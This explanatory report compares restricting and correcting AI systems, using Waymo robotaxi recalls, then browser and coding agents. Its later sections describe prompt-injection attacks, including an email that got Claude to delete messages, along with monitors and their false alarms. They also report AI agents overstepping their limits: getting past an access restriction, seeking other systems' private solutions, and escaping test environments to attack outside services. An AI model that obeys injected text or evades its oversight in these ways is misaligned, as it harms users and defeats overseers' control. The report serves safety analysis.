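where μ(a) is the average prediction for a quantity such as the highest water temperature, σ(a) is how much the networks disagree, u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, α is 2, and the networks predict 7 °C for an economical setting. If their disagreement is 0.6 °C, the sum is 8.2 and the program discards the setting. If more data reduce the disagreement to 0.3 °C, the sum is 7.6 and the program may use it. As with the robust shields, part of the price therefore falls as data accumulate.

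Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get people to put a number on how bad it would be to exceed a limit, although some small violations were acceptable. The taxi operator would have the same difficulty with errors. The operator may find it easier to decide whether avoiding one more error is worth 3,800 trips than to choose a number with nothing to compare it to.

### Staying out of the pilot's way

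The US Air Force went furthest in limiting how much usefulness a safeguard takes away. Since 2014, it has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The pilot is a person rather than a learned policy, but the system works like a backup controller. It continuously compares a possible recovery path with a digital terrain map. If recovery is about to become impossible, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

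The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

This ranking determines when the system acts. An aircraft diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees loses 100 metres of height per second. A system that acted three seconds earlier than necessary would take control 300 metres higher, where many pilots still intend to pull up themselves. Waiting until the last moment avoids most of those interruptions, but it leaves little margin if the map is wrong or the aircraft responds more slowly than expected.

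The approach suits fighter jets because pulling up almost always leads to safety and takes only a few seconds. A taxi could use it for emergency braking. It would help much less on a flooded road, where the last safe moment comes before the car enters the water and may be hard to recognise.

### Who bears each cost

In a cooling plant, one party bears most of the harm from limits that are too strict or too loose. Google pays for the electricity that cautious limits waste and would also suffer if its servers overheated, so it has good reason to set the limits sensibly. The exception is the emissions, which affect everyone. A fighter pilot likewise puts up with the interruptions and bears much of the risk of a crash.

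On public roads, the losses are spread more widely. When a taxi company restricts its fleet, it loses fares, and passengers wait longer or find another way to travel. When it relies on a safeguard instead, the errors the safeguard misses can injure pedestrians who never chose to take part, and stopped cars delay other traffic, including ambulances. A company that doesn't pay for all this harm will be inclined to restrict its fleet too little.

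Substitution has the opposite effect. If a passenger crashes in a human-driven car because no robotaxi was available, the crash doesn't appear in the robotaxi company's record. A company under public scrutiny, or a regulator who looks only at its fleet, can therefore believe that a broad restriction only improves safety.

In the example, the restriction costs the company 196,000 euros a year in lost profit. If people err once in 1,000 trips, it also causes 39 errors in other vehicles, for which the company pays nothing. A regulator who wants to reduce the total number of errors has to count those too, which requires knowing how the passengers travelled instead.

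## Three faults in Waymo's robotaxis and three responses

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo corrected the software for school buses while the service continued, kept its cars away from likely floods, and took them off freeways until it had new software. These cases are easier to compare than examples from different industries because one company ran much the same cars in all three.

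### How Waymo trains and checks its driver

Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three programs built from one large AI model. The Driver steers the car, the Simulator generates traffic, and the Critic judges the driving. In an inner learning loop, the Driver practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In an outer loop, the Critic finds poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the Driver on them and tests it in simulation before releasing the new version.

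The outer loop is a permanent procedure for correcting known errors. It may be weak because all three programs come from the same model. If that model tends to misread a row of traffic cones, the Driver may steer between them and the Critic may fail to detect the error.

Waymo also has a runtime safeguard, a separate layer in the car that checks every path the Driver proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes this layer as a "hard backstop" against paths that break physical limits or traffic laws or risk a collision. The layer is itself an AI system, and Waymo uses reinforcement learning techniques in it too, so it is not a shield with a mathematical guarantee. Neither post gives figures for how often the layer intervenes or misses a dangerous path.

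In its recall filings for the three faults, Waymo doesn't attribute them to reinforcement learning or mention the validation layer. But the cars followed the dangerous paths, so whatever onboard checks they had at the time failed to stop them.

### Flooded roads: a restriction within hours

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The flood swept the car away, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, but nobody was hurt.

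Driving slowly into water on an open road does not obviously break a traffic law or lead to a collision, so the validation layer may have had no basis for rejecting it.

A dispatcher could have recognised the situation without using the car's sensors. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain. On the same day, Waymo excluded more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather rules and map changes for all 3,791 cars in the recall. It also suspended its service in San Antonio. When newspapers reported the recall in May, its cars were driving there again, but without passengers.

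The restriction left the fault in place. Unless Waymo has since changed the software, a car that meets unexpected deep water on a fast road may still slow down and drive in. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. In May, NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended filing, but Waymo does not appear to have submitted that filing by the end of November, seven months after the accident. One reason for the delay may be that the obvious remedy, stopping whenever the car detects such water, could cause a rear-end collision if the car stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road.

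Flooding incidents also seem to have continued under the restriction. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS doesn't date the incidents, and some of the Texas ones may have happened before the new limits. The pause in Georgia, however, suggests that the April limits were too narrow or that the weather rules did not take effect in time. The recall concerned only faster roads, so the restriction may not have covered flooded side streets. Waymo responded with a broader restriction, which it could again impose immediately.

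### Freeways: withdrawal, new software and another withdrawal

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public on 12 November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. At a press event the week before, a Waymo engineering director said that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction work and police activity can be different there, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo therefore knew that these situations needed attention, but did not yet know that its cars would fail in them.

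The first failures described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) were six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, meant to improve how the cars responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults call for different corrections, since better recognition won't help if the software detects the cones but gives more weight to another hazard. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

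Waymo's new software addressed both reasons. It recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closed zone. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June on the cars capable of driverless freeway trips. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

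According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives that day for the restart in Phoenix. Perhaps the dates differ because the cars first drove without passengers. The withdrawal lasted about ten weeks if counted from 19 May to 29 July.

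The software did not remove the fault, and in the autumn the cars again entered closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises a later recall filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May.

Whether it made the fault rarer is unclear. Freeway service covered five metropolitan areas by November, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period. The two filings may also differ in how they count cases where several cars enter the same closure.

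Another incident shows how narrowly a correction can apply. On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that someone could clear debris. A Waymo car tried to get past them, and several officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and this patrol was on an open freeway.

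California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited the Interstate 280 incident and three cars that had entered a construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The agency called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rules it had adopted in April let it restrict particular operations, so Waymo could keep serving surface streets. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits.

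Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A remedy was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

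To get the California ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Suspending freeway rides has a considerable but limited effect on Waymo's business. The company was providing over half a million trips a week, and its service on surface streets continues. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the largest loss to be in airport trips, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

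### School buses: a correction without a restriction

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the road, despite the rule that cars must wait to protect the bus's passengers.

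Waymo's first known case of the fault was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's school district had counted six violations since May, three months before the August release that Waymo blamed for them. At least one violation must therefore have had another cause, which a fix for that release might not correct.

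### The dispute in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and late 2025. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo car was still in the road. The district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused. It believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

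Such a restriction would have been easy to enforce but very broad, closing the service for over eight hours on every school day, including when many people commute. In Austin, Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If the restriction had prevented 3,000 trips a week, an invented figure, Waymo would have given up 2,000 trips for each violation avoided, which is a lot if the violation would have harmed nobody but not if it would have killed a child.

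Koopman proposes cheaper options in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours, or used online bus-tracking software to route the cars around school buses. He doesn't think a company should decide alone whether to keep operating while its cars repeatedly break a traffic law. He suggests a system like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or to exclude the situation from its domain.

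A reader replied to Koopman that robotaxis might be less safe in a few rare situations and still save many lives overall. This is a good argument against taking all the robotaxis off the road, but a much weaker one against routing them around school buses, which would preserve nearly all of the benefit.

Waymo also defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November software had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. The two claims may cover different periods, since Peña was describing the cars after the correction and Koopman was describing their record up to early 2026.

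Neither man published the figures needed to check his claim, which depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. If Waymo's cars met 1,500 a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be one in 1,000, but if they met 150, it would be one in 100. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate. Peña also pointed out that Waymo's cars were in twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That is a strong record in general, but it doesn't show how the cars behave at a school bus.

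### When the remote operator answered "No"

Violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

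Here the car was right at first, and asking a person made things worse. A wrong "No" sends the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer, so Waymo could require two operators to agree before a stopped car passes a school bus. If each operator gave a wrong "No" once in 100 cases, independently of the other, both would do so once in 10,000. But two operators who see the same poor image might well make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the stop arms folded back, whatever the operator said.

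Four human drivers passed the same bus before the Waymo car did, and another passed it afterward. This supports Waymo's point that people often break this law, and that a human-driven car replacing a robotaxi would not always stop. But one incident isn't enough to tell whether human drivers or robotaxis break the law more often.

Another accident happened near a school the same month. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In NHTSA's description, no school bus was involved, so neither the November correction nor a route around buses would have made a difference. A broader restriction that banned driving near schools at drop-off time would have kept this car away, although a human driver in its place might also have hit the child.

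### What the federal investigations can settle

NHTSA opened an investigation into the school bus violations in October 2025, after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, began its own in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 cars. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

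Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the violations continued through the winter and then stopped. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would have committed about 15 violations in ten school weeks in Austin, so having none is very unlikely to be luck. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities pursue it. NHTSA can check whether the violations stopped by comparing Waymo's driving records with video from the buses.

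If they did, the correction eventually worked, but it took about six months rather than eight weeks, which strengthens the case for a temporary restriction. In December, Waymo treated the problem as solved and saw no need for one. Whatever caused the remaining violations, a restriction that lasted until several school weeks had passed without a violation would have covered the winter, when the remedy was failing.

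### Comparing the three responses

| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Waymo knew | The car detected the water but drove in | Cars missed closures or gave other hazards more weight | Cars drove on to avoid blocking the bus; some earlier violations remained unexplained |
| What Waymo did | Excluded risky weather and places | Left freeways, changed the software and returned | Changed the software, but kept driving in school hours |
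| How long it took | Same day for the restriction; no final remedy apparent after seven months | About ten weeks from withdrawal to public return | Eight weeks from the first known case to the last installation |
| What recurred | Cars entered flooded streets, leading to pauses in two states in May | 11 incidents in October and November, then another withdrawal | Violations after the fix; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |

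The freeway case offers the most useful comparison because the fault stayed roughly the same while the response changed. The cars could not enter closed freeway lanes while they were kept off freeways, but they entered them again after returning with new software. This favours restricting the cars until a fix is shown to work, at least where they can use surface streets instead. It doesn't show that withdrawing them from freeways made travel safer overall.

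Comparisons between the faults are much weaker. A car encounters deep floodwater only in certain storms but may pass school buses twice every school day, so a dry month without a flooding incident is little evidence that the restriction works. The chance that anyone notices a violation also differs. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. Closer monitoring may therefore explain some of the difference between the two cities.

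The tasks also differ in difficulty. A school bus looks much the same everywhere and has one clear signal for "stop". Construction crews, however, arrange cones and signs in many ways, and the depth of water is hard to judge from its surface. A successful correction for buses may therefore be weak evidence that one would work for floods.

Waymo also chose each response to suit the fault. It could restrict driving in flooded areas while losing little service, since most of its service runs in dry weather. Stopping in Austin at school times would have lost it some of its busiest hours every weekday, so it relied on a correction there. If the faults that can be avoided with little lost service are also easier to manage in other ways, restriction will look better than it is. Waymo could reduce this problem by publishing how many stopped buses, freeway closures and flooded roads its cars encounter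 under each software version, and how often they respond correctly.

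## The same choice for software agents that use computers

Waymo could name in a few words each situation where its cars erred, such as flooded roads or stopped school buses. That is much harder for developers of software agents built on language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents browse websites, write and run code, and operate other programs. At each step, the agent reads a web page or the output of a command, then picks an action such as a click or another command. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, carries out its actions and passes back the results.

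Developers now train these models partly by reinforcement learning. *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the methods used to train the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Anthropic rewards its Claude models in training when they recognise and refuse malicious instructions planted in simulated web pages.

An operator can check a ramp with a rain gauge, but the danger to a browser agent may be a single sentence in an email. For an agent that works for days, the danger may be a series of steps that each look harmless. Operators also often lack a model from which to compute a shield. The shield for the water tank needed only limits on how fast water flows in and out, but nobody can write down such limits for everything a web page might contain. Whether an action is wrong also depends on what the user wanted. Deleting 200 emails is correct if the user asked for it, but not if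 the instruction came from a stranger's message.

### Keeping a browser agent off some websites

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or document. Anthropic tested Claude against such attacks before giving 1,000 subscribers a trial version of its browser agent in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new protections, in 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. In one case, an email claiming to come from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking the user.

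Anthropic responded with restrictions and safeguards. It blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content, and let users grant or withdraw access to individual websites. Claude also had to ask before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. With the new protections, the attacks' success rate fell to 11.2 percent. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode in which Claude acts without most confirmations, so they don't show how much the confirmations help.

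Blocking websites does more to limit the damage from an attack than to prevent it. An agent that can't open a bank's website can't transfer money there, even if an email contains instructions to do so. But the email with instructions to delete messages arrived in an inbox that the user had good reason to let Claude read. Companies can also limit Claude to approved domains, which is stricter but offers little protection if an approved site displays text written by strangers.

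The software developer Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such agents without complete protection. The figure is the share of attacks that succeed, so the number of successful attacks also depends on how often agents encounter them. Suppose 1,000 users' agents each open 100 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. The agents would encounter ten attacks a day, and about one would succeed. At a success rate of 1.4 percent, about one a week would succeed. But attackers can quickly copy whatever works, so the number of attacks may rise.

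### Better scores and a harder test

The 1.4 percent was measured in November 2025, when Anthropic tested a newer model, Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment to combine techniques already known to work. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a harder test in 2026, with attacks by professionals who specialise in finding weaknesses.

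| Test | Claude model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional attackers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026, professional attackers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with the safeguards of 2026 |

In the earlier test, the November safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5. In the harder test, they stopped only about one in 20. The two tests had somewhat different settings, but the main lesson is probably the same as with the Go program KataGo, which learned to resist the attacks it had trained against and then lost to new ones. For a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent, again for a combination of known techniques.

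Opus 5 resisted far more of the new attacks even without added safeguards, so correcting the model itself helped. The newer safeguards include a classifier, a program that compares each action with the user's request and blocks the action before it runs if the two don't match. With these safeguards, attacks on another model, Fable 5, succeeded 0.3 percent of the time, and Anthropic rated all of the successful attacks as low in severity. Anthropic adds each new successful attack to its training material and acknowledges that attackers' methods keep changing.

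### Withholding a dangerous ability

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra by task and by user. Astra was its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced tasks of this kind. OpenAI planned to allow these tasks first for a group of testers and then for more people who defend computer systems.

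A dispatcher can close a ramp without relying on the robot's judgement, but a model can refuse a dangerous request only if it recognises the danger, and it may miss a request that somebody has disguised. OpenAI therefore added separate classifiers that can stop suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards may also flag legitimate work. This is a particular nuisance for defenders, because a person testing their own company's network may issue many of the same commands as an attacker.

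OpenAI also tested whether its models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Fast Company Middle East reports that, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48.2 percent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test after an incident in July 2026, so the result suggests it corrected the behaviour in situations like that one. The result is weaker evidence about situations OpenAI had not yet encountered.

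### Requests that users approve without reading

A confirmation request protects users only if they read it, and research on phones suggests that many won't. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. If users read an agent's requests equally rarely, and recognised every harmful one they read, confirmations would stop about one harmful action in six. This evidence is indirect, and people may pay more attention to an agent working in their own inbox.

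Asking users to approve every click probably makes the problem worse, because nearly all the requests are for harmless actions and users learn that approving them has no bad consequences. In 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve every action its browser agent takes. The classifier now approves actions it classifies as safe, though users can switch this off. With fewer requests, users may read the remaining ones more carefully. But if the classifier wrongly approves a harmful action, no person will see it before it happens.

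Even a careful user can miss harm that results from a sequence of actions. Someone who approves "read the customer list", "create a document" and "share the document" one at a time, hours apart, may not notice that the agent is about to send the customer list to a stranger.

### Monitoring a whole run

OpenAI had this problem with an internal model it had trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several incidents during limited use by staff. In one, a user told the model to post its results only in an internal chat, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed those instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. In another, the model tried to obtain other systems'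 private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and made several changes before it restored limited access. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the run and alert the user. The user can look at the record and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

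OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, but a stricter reviewer might have rated it by the harm it could have done.

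On 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI reported no further serious cases of the model getting round its safeguards. But it had designed the safeguards in response to the incidents it replayed, so the replays are a weak test of how well the safeguards work against other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since, but it doesn't say how many there were.

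### Predicting that a run will fail

Published research gives a better idea of how often such monitors interrupt successful runs. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to predict, from the record of an unfinished run, whether a group of software agents would fail at its task. Producing examples with known outcomes takes a lot of work because somebody has to run the agents and check the result. Editing old runs doesn't avoid this work, because the old label may no longer be correct. When the researchers changed a step in failed runs and let the agents continue, 85.7 percent of the continuations they could verify succeeded.

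Their method instead makes the existing examples harder for the monitor. Let L(Θ, V) be the monitor's prediction error on a batch of examples, where Θ stands for the weights that training adjusts and V for a small temporary change to some of the monitor's weights. Each training step first looks for

V* = the permitted change that makes L(Θ, V) largest,

and then adjusts Θ so that L(Θ, V*) falls. To find V* approximately, the program calculates which changes would raise the error fastest, tries a step in that direction and halves it until the error really rises. The idea is that a monitor that predicts correctly despite such disturbances relies less on fragile clues. In use, the monitor works without them.

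The researchers tested monitors of two sizes on two collections of recorded runs. AFTraj-2K covers mathematics, coding and tool use. StepShield covers safety incidents, and its test runs came from types of incident that the monitor had not trained on. The best version correctly classified 91.5 percent of runs in AFTraj-2K and 90.3 percent in StepShield. The best earlier failure monitors in the comparison reached 88.8 and 79.2 percent.

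Most of this accuracy came from ordinary training. Without the disturbances, the same monitors were between 5.6 percentage points less accurate and 0.6 points more accurate. The largest difference was for the smaller monitor on StepShield, which suggests the method may help most with unfamiliar incidents.

A monitor with an accuracy above 90 percent can also raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of failures, the monitors raised a false alarm in 32 to 53 percent of successful runs, depending on the monitor and the collection. If an agent failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with the lowest of these false-alarm rates would catch about 48 failures and interrupt about 300 successful runs. That may be acceptable for an agent that handles payments if an interruption only makes the user glance at the record, but users who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking.

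In one coding run, an agent wrote a correct function for the median, and a second agent replaced it with one for the maximum while checking it. The monitor gave its warning two steps before the test program reported an error, which left time to restore the correct function. If the mistaken step had sent an email to a customer instead, the warning would have come too late.

### Pausing the agents altogether

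A monitor also needs a working way to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later.

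OpenAI had already paused some of its work that summer, after models in a July cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services. It paused runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools. It also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay.

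After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report. OpenAI later said it had resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, which suggests that the pause did not affect customers. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

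OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its research systems. It had kept a few services connected to the outside after the July attack, for example to record measurements. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

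The biggest difference between restricting a robot and restricting a software agent is that a capable software agent may look for a way around the restriction to reach its goal, which a delivery robot doesn't do when a ramp is closed. The software agent's operator therefore has to test a restriction against agents that are trying to escape it, and repeat the test as the agents improve.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. They practise browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This keeps much of the usefulness that an outright ban on browsing would lose, although stored pages can't reproduce everything that happens on live websites. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but doesn't say what those safeguards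 would have to achieve.

In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

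OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes stages that resemble the gradual widening of an operating domain. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. As access widens, first to staff and then to customers, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. Each new stage requires a safety review. The document still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI had held back. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also at the Critical level, in the same month, with broader monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

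### Patching the software around the agent

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its harness. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model, called the engineer, to do this. After the agent attempts a batch of tasks, the engineer receives a summary of the failures and writes a patch, a short piece of code that can intervene at four points: at the start of a task, before the agent chooses an action, before the action runs, and after the result arrives. For example, the patch can rewrite or block an action before it runs.

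The unchanged agent then repeats the whole batch with the patch installed, including the tasks that it completed the first time. The engineer's reward is

Δ = [(R₁′ − R₁) + (R₂′ − R₂) + … + (Rₙ′ − Rₙ)] / n,

where Rᵢ is the agent's reward on task i without the patch and Rᵢ′ its reward with it. A patch that fixes two tasks and spoils two others therefore earns nothing if each task counts only as a success or a failure. The engineer first learned from about 1,000 patches that a larger model had written and that had worked. It then practised by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 sets of failures, writing eight patches for each set and learning from those that did better than the average of the eight.

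Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and database queries. They also fine-tuned the agent itself (trained it further on examples) and then trained a new engineer for the improved agent.

| Arrangement | Household tasks | Shopping | Databases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.6% | 31.2% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Original agent with patches | 53.2% | 42.2% | 65.3% | 53.6% |
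| Fine-tuned agent | 71.2% | 42.6% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned agent with patches | 84.0% | 43.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

Patches alone raised the average by 9.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone raised it by 14.9 points, so it was the better single measure here. Adding patches to the fine-tuned agent still raised the average by another 5.0 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the household tasks, while success in shopping hardly changed.

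A patch could fit only the failures it was written for, so the researchers also tested patches on new tasks. The engineer received ten failures from each of the three environments and wrote one patch for each environment. Success on the remaining 1,270 tasks rose by an average of 8.9 points over three repetitions. Patches by two much larger models that had no such training lowered success slightly on average. The engineer also wrote patches for 20 other agents, based on each agent's own failures, and every agent's average success rose.

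The patches also introduced new errors. In household tasks that involve two objects, the original agent's success fell from 47.5 to 39.3 percent. When the researchers switched off parts of the patches, the largest losses came from removing interventions before an action runs (3.9 points) and after its result arrives (3.3 points). An intervention before an action works much like a runtime safeguard, but it lacks a shield's guarantee because the engineer learns only which code tends to raise success. If the reward doesn't count harm, a patch that helps the agent finish more tasks by taking more risks would earn a good score.

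The method also requires tasks that the agent can repeat without consequences. That is easy in a simulated shop, but in a real shop the agent would order the goods again each time.

### Limits that need no model of the web

A developer can't compute a shield for the whole web, but ordinary software can still enforce narrow limits around an agent. Suppose a shopping agent pays through an account that accepts at most 50 euros per purchase and 200 euros per day. Even if an attacker takes full control of the agent, purchases through that account can't exceed 200 euros a day. Like the backup brake in the car, the limits work however the agent reasons, as long as it can't change them or reach another account. They don't prevent mistaken purchases within the limits, such as the wrong shoes for 49 euros.

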